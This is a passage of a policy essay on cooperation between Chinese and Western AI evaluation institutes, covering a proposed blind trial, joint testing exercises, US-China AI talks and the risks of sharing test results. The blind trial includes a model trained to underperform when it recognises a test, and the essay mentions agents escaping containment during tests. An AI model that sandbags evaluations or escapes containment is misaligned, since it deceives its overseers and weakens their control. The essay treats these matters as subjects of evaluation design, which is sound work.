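A scheme like this can help a government find gaps in its own arrangements or choose partners, but it cannot show that two institutes would get the same result. The World Internet Conference itself notes that different benchmarks and red-team tasks may lead to different conclusions about the same model, and it recommends joint evaluations.

### A blind trial

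Medical laboratories check their accuracy by analysing identical samples whose contents only an organiser knows. AI institutes could do something similar. An organiser acceptable to both sides, perhaps Singapore's institute, would take an open-weight model and prepare four versions of it:

- the original
- one without its safety training
- one with extra training in hacking
- one trained to underperform when it recognises a test

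The organiser would keep the weights on its own servers and offer the four versions through identical interfaces under neutral names. Evaluators might recognise the underlying model from its style but would not know which version was which. Hiding names is practical, since UK AISI has described an international exercise that labelled its models A to D.

In the first round, the institutes would use the same tasks, instructions, language, token budget and scoring rules. In the second, each would use its own methods to try to get the strongest performance it could from every version. Both would submit their scores, logs and written conclusions to the organiser before seeing the other's. Each would also rescore a random sample of transcripts without knowing which institute had produced them. Disagreement in the first round would point to errors in running or scoring the tests. If the institutes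 agreed in the first round but disagreed in the second, the likely cause would be differences in elicitation.

The two institutes would have to decide in advance what counts as agreement. Suppose they require the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference between their success rates to lie within 10 percentage points of zero. With 40 runs each and success rates near 50%, the interval extends about 22 points either side of the measured difference, so they could not meet this standard even if their measured rates were identical. With 400 runs each, it extends about 7 points, and they could claim agreement if the measured difference was 3 points or less.

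A national institute could afford 400 long runs. UK AISI estimated that one run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, so 400 runs would cost about $18,000 for each version. If the institutes agreed on a stopping rule beforehand, they could save money with optstop, a free tool from UK AISI that stops a test once its estimate is precise enough. The closed networks and live monitoring needed to test a model with extra hacking skills and no safeguards would cost more than the runs. After UK AISI's accident in July 2026, neither side should accept a trial with open internet access.

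Success in this trial would be good evidence of competence but almost none of independence, because nobody has a reason to protect an unnamed model. The organiser could therefore add a third round with new tasks and the developers' names attached, using one Chinese and one American open-weight model. If the Chinese institute reported better results for the Chinese model once it knew the name, but not for the American one, outsiders would have reason to suspect favouritism. The same check would apply to CAISI. Both institutes might show less favouritism than usual, however, because they would know outsiders were watching for it.

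## Effects on international evaluation cooperation

China's evaluators and the Western institutes would have to know each other fairly well before agreeing on a blind trial, but they could try easier things first. The table lists six forms of cooperation on testing, roughly in order of how much trust they require.

| Form of cooperation | What it involves | What CnAISDA could do now | What would need a real testing body |
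|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of methods | Each side explains how it tests | Most of it, through workshops like the one in July 2026 | Explaining lessons from dangerous tests of its own |
| Shared tasks | Both sides use the same questions or simulated networks | Collect tasks from its members, including tasks in Mandarin | Keeping private tasks secret and replacing old ones |
| Joint testing | Both sides run agreed tests on one model and compare scores | Nominate a member, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Committing staff and computing power to every round |
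| Exchange of results | Each side tells the other what it found, including unpublished findings | Pass on what its members have published | Having confidential results, and permission to share them |
| Mutual recognition | Each side accepts the other's result without repeating the test | Nothing | A track record and fixed reporting rules |
| Access to each other's models | Each side tests the other's models, ideally before release | Nothing beyond what any user can do | Secure facilities and authority over developers |

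Institutes need much more trust in each other once they exchange unpublished results. They can check other shared work by reading the method, trying the tasks or repeating the test, but a foreign institute cannot check a confidential finding about an unreleased model. CnAISDA can contribute quite a lot to exchanges of checkable work because its members have methods, tasks and evaluators. It has little to offer in exchanges of unpublished results, since it has no known test results of its own and cannot order a developer to hand anything over.

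Trading model access would also be lopsided, because British and American institutes can already download most of the leading Chinese models. A Chinese institute would have to offer something else, such as unreleased models or developers' internal records. Export rules could hinder this. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) notes that two Chinese ministries have proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control catalogue. The ministries said that normal international exchanges could continue, but it is unclear whether lending unreleased weights to a foreign institute would qualify.

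### The international network

The network of AISIs that first met in San Francisco in 2024 is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members adopted the name in December 2025 after talks in San Diego, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a release from Britain's technology department, DSIT. Britain became the network's coordinator at the same time. The network still has only its ten founding members, which do not include China, although dropping "safety" from the name might have made it easier for China to join.

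Network members have published three joint testing exercises, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the February exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The full report on that exercise, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has chapters on Mandarin and Cantonese. The network has therefore tested models in Chinese without a Chinese institute, so language skills alone are not a strong reason to admit one.

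The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents and had two strands, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which two models acted as agents on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including Mandarin. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people then checked the judgements.

The agents passed only about 40% of the tests in English, marginally better than their overall result in other languages. In its best language, one agent passed about 57% and the other about 35%. The highest pass rates in an earlier exercise based on conversation were around 99%, but the models and topics were different, so the drop is only weak evidence that agents are harder to make safe. The judge models disagreed with the human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, and were too lenient in most languages.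 A Chinese and a Western institute using different judge models could therefore score identical transcripts quite differently.

Britain led the other strand, on cyber attack. Evaluators from Britain, the EU and Australia ran two open models on CyBench and a second hacking benchmark, with ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They varied one setting at a time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's accuracy and barely affected the other's. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, although UK AISI warned that this might not hold for more capable models. Mythos Preview, by contrast, was still improving at 100 million tokens. The evaluators found that the agents ran into software bugs on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so some of those failures may have come from the test environment.

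Such findings are the main product of the exercises. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the full report on the agent tests, states that the members cared more about method than about scores. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published its own CyBench results in the same month, could have used help with method, since three foreign teams running the same benchmark would probably have asked why the laboratory stopped each model so early.

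Joining an exercise does not give an institute much say in it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists each member's documented role in all three exercises and finds that the institutes that led each one also ran the models. For the agent tests, Kenya wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but no document shows that it ran a model. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Adan and colleagues nevertheless use it as their example of "execution without design", meaning that it ran tests that others had designed. Their evidence comes from published documents, so some members may have done more than the record shows.

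If CnAISDA joined in its current form, its position would probably be close to Kenya's at first. Its members could supply tasks and annotators straight away, and the Shanghai laboratory has the engineers to run models. But to help design an exercise, China would need a body that could commit staff for months and represent more than one laboratory. Chinese officials want other countries to treat China as a leading AI power, so they would presumably grow dissatisfied with only annotating tests that other countries designed.

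The network has also begun to write down what its members agree on. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points, including that evaluators should state a test's purpose in advance, make the test repeatable and report how uncertain the results are. Members then completed a first guide to best practice, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presented around the time of their July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guide covers comparability, elicitation, record-keeping and common bugs. Chinese evaluators can read all of this for free, but by staying outside the network they miss the debates over drafts and the experience of working out why their results differ from those of members.

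It is not clear why China remains outside the international network of AI safety institutes. In February 2025, DigiChina thought the lack of a Chinese AISI had been at least part of the reason, but expected opposition to Chinese participation to persist once there was one. Nearly two years later, that expectation looks right. China can base an argument for admission on the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which it and the other signatories promised to support an "internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier AI safety. A Chinese institute that ran its own tests would strengthen that argument on technical grounds, but would not remove members' political objections.

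### Singapore and the Beijing Academy

Individual countries can also cooperate with Chinese testers. Singapore, a member of the network, has done red-teaming work with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), one of CnAISDA's founders. Red-teaming is a sensible place to begin because testers from two countries can attack a model through its ordinary interface and compare findings without either side sharing weights or secret test items.

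The United States made work with BAAI harder in March 2025 by placing it on the Entity List. Suppliers now need a US licence to send BAAI any goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, even from a third country such as Singapore. The listing does not forbid conversation, and the rules generally exclude public material, so BAAI can still download Inspect and read the network's guidance. That exclusion does not cover unpublished test software. American officials may also avoid a listed organisation even where the law lets them work with it.

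Because CnAISDA is an association, this problem extends to its other members. A foreign institute that gives it unpublished material cannot be sure that BAAI will not receive it. A separate testing body with its own employees and secure storage could credibly promise to control who sees the material. But the US government might list that body too, especially if it had ties to the security services.

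### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China may be losing interest in CnAISDA as its representative abroad. In September 2025, before the World AI Cooperation Organization launched, Geopolitechs predicted that the new organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. On this view, the internet regulator would handle only domestic rules, while the new organisation would represent China and its allies abroad, including at the United Nations.

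The prediction has not come true so far. CnAISDA held its evaluation workshop in the same week of July 2026 that China launched the new organisation, and the organisers promised further research on testing. Geopolitechs also likened the new organisation to the British, French and American institutes. This is a poor comparison because an international organisation representing several countries could not easily test models for one government, and a developer might be reluctant to share unreleased weights with a body that has foreign members.

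However, the organisation could take over diplomacy, which is most of what CnAISDA does. CnAISDA would then have to find another purpose or fade away. Testing would be an obvious choice, so losing its diplomatic role might make CnAISDA more likely to become an evaluator.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The two governments also talk to each other directly. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) traces these official talks to a summit discussion in 2023 and a dedicated meeting in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

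The US and Chinese governments each announced on 26 September, after the Washington summit, that they want a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Both also confirmed a dialogue on AI, but under different names. The White House fact sheet called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised a meeting by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

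Neither arrangement has much detail yet. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement. They may still be right, even though they published a few hours before the fact sheet came out, because a fact sheet is one government's summary of a meeting. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. In November, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described the channel as a mechanism the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore", which is much weaker than agreeing to set one up.

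The only evidence of a plan to exchange testing methods comes from American statements. During the Beijing summit in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a protocol on best practices to stop criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. In New York on 10 November, in remarks that the Treasury published, he said only that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". By contrast, he described the incident channel in the same speech as something the two sides had already agreed to, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

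Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites Xinhua, China's state news agency, which reported that Xi proposed that the two countries work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. According to The Straits Times, Beijing's summary of the meeting called for more coordination on both points. Neither Chinese account, as reported, includes a promise of an exchange on testing before release. Beijing may regard that subject as one for officials rather than presidents.

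A dispute over chips had raised tensions before the meeting. Washington announced its new limits on renting advanced chips abroad three days beforehand, and Beijing warned of countermeasures the next day. The presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua security centre that co-hosted CnAISDA's July workshop, told The Straits Times that a key test of the summits was whether their agreements turned into working arrangements.

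An exchange on testing would soon raise the question of who should attend for China, since no single Chinese body has both the authority and the expertise. CnAISDA was created for such meetings and could send people from both Shanghai and Beijing, but they could not make commitments for any ministry. Lee and Hedlin add that an incident channel would currently carry little of value because neither country's AI companies supply the information it would need. They also note that the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force is designing ways to report incidents but has no power to enforce them.

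### Whether a capable evaluator would help

The case for a capable Chinese evaluator as an aid to cooperation is that some dangers from AI cross borders, and governments that want to reduce them together have to agree on what a model can do. On this view, they can agree only if each has testers whose work the other can follow, and China has no such testers who work for the government as a whole. Creating a body of them would therefore make cooperation easier.

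The claim about borders is the strongest, because a criminal in any country can download an open-weight model made in China, and American agents have already broken into a platform that developers use worldwide. Rivals have cooperated over shared dangers before. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both sides benefited from fewer accidents, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

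Agreement on the facts matters less for broad political promises than for specific warnings. Biden and Xi did not need a test result to agree that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But suppose UK AISI told the Chinese government that a new Chinese model had completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts. Chinese officials would want to know whether that was alarming, whether the British had run the test properly, and whether the developer should delay the release. To answer those questions, Chinese evaluators would have to repeat the test, or at least read the logs and understand them.

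Cold War experience supports the claim that each side needs its own testers. American and Soviet scientists worked together on methods for verifying nuclear limits, including a Joint Verification Experiment that Bucknall and colleagues credit with helping to advance arms control agreements. Each government could ask its own specialists whether to believe the other's measurements. The network's exercises also support this claim, because small differences in set-up changed the results even when friendly institutes had agreed on a plan.

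As Lee and Hedlin say, China has no dedicated central body with a mandate like that of the American institute, but it does have people who can follow foreign tests. Academic contact is also extensive. Bucknall and colleagues found that China had been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. A new body would therefore add relatively little expertise. It would help cooperation by providing a single point of contact, with the right to see Chinese models and a government official obliged to read its reports.

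So the argument is strongest for the later rows of the table, where cooperation depends on a body with results and authority. It gives less support to the prediction that cooperation would follow, because even highly competent evaluators in Shanghai would not get BAAI removed from the Entity List or persuade a reluctant network member to admit China.

A stronger Chinese evaluator might make some talks less comfortable. Bessent said in May that he did not think China would be discussing AI with the United States if China were ahead, and that Washington would put "US best practices, US values" into its approach and "roll those out to the world". An evaluator with its own evidence could tell its government which American practices were worth adopting and which mostly suited American companies. Negotiations would take longer, but China would be more likely to keep an agreement that its own experts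 had examined.

### Leaks, weaknesses and rival systems

Cooperation on testing could spread dangerous knowledge. A good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen is partly a list of the steps that experts find difficult. Bucknall and colleagues single out tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers because they involve information that matters to national security. They also warn that a partner could hide a backdoor in jointly built software, and that safety research could improve a rival's models. For example, an elicitation technique that gets a model to show its full hacking ability in a test also makes the model better at hacking outside the test.

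Proposals for cooperation between rivals usually call for choosing subjects carefully. Bucknall and colleagues judge that methods for verifying claims about AI systems and shared protocols may be more suitable than other areas. Even allies are normally selective about what they share. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute similarly advises evaluators to be open about methods but not about details that would enable misuse or spoil the test.

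The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, proposes three levels of disclosure in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*: to the public, to trusted experts only, and to nobody outside. The middle level would be very hard to use between China and the United States, because each government would have to trust the other's experts with material it kept from its own public. The leak objection has no good answer in biology and chemistry, so joint work should leave out the details of those tests for now.

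Containment would be a much safer subject to start with, because knowing how to monitor an agent and cut its connection would help a rival very little in an attack. UK AISI and developers in both countries have had trouble keeping agents inside a test. UK AISI has already published an account of its accident, so a Chinese institute could begin by reading it and describing an accident of its own.

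Test results can be sensitive even when the methods are not. If CAISI told a Chinese counterpart that a particular jailbreak defeated an American model, Chinese hackers could use it until the developer repaired the fault. A rival could also use a full set of scores to work out how large the gap between the two countries was. Institutes can partly reduce these risks by waiting for repairs before sharing results and by reporting how serious a fault is without explaining how to exploit it. The risks are small for open-weight models, since anyone can run the tests. Britain and the United States, for example, published Kimi K3's hacking scores.

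Some weaknesses cannot be fixed quickly. A government that finds a model can break into its power grid will not want to tell a rival, and one that finds the same weakness in the rival's grid may prefer to keep the advantage. Either government could still use the incident channel to warn that a dangerous model is loose and say which systems to disconnect. Such a warning would reveal little, but the recipient would have to act without seeing the evidence, which requires trust that the two governments lack.

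The objection about rival systems is that, in the longer term, a China with a strong evaluator might settle on its own tasks and danger thresholds and lose interest in anyone else's results. The World AI Cooperation Organization could spread Chinese methods among its members while the network spread its own. A developer selling in both groups of countries would then have to pass two sets of tests, and a government that wanted to ignore a foreign warning could say that its own test had found nothing.

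Overlap between Chinese and Western evaluations would help keep the two systems from diverging. Keeping China's evaluators weak would not prevent divergence, because TC260 and the industry ministry are writing standards and benchmarks anyway. Chinese laboratories already use Inspect and American benchmarks, and both sides could keep running a small set of common public tasks on each major open-weight model alongside their national tests. Neither would have to give up its own thresholds or share secrets. This overlap takes little effort to maintain today, but would be much harder to restore after regulators on each side had written separate tests into law.
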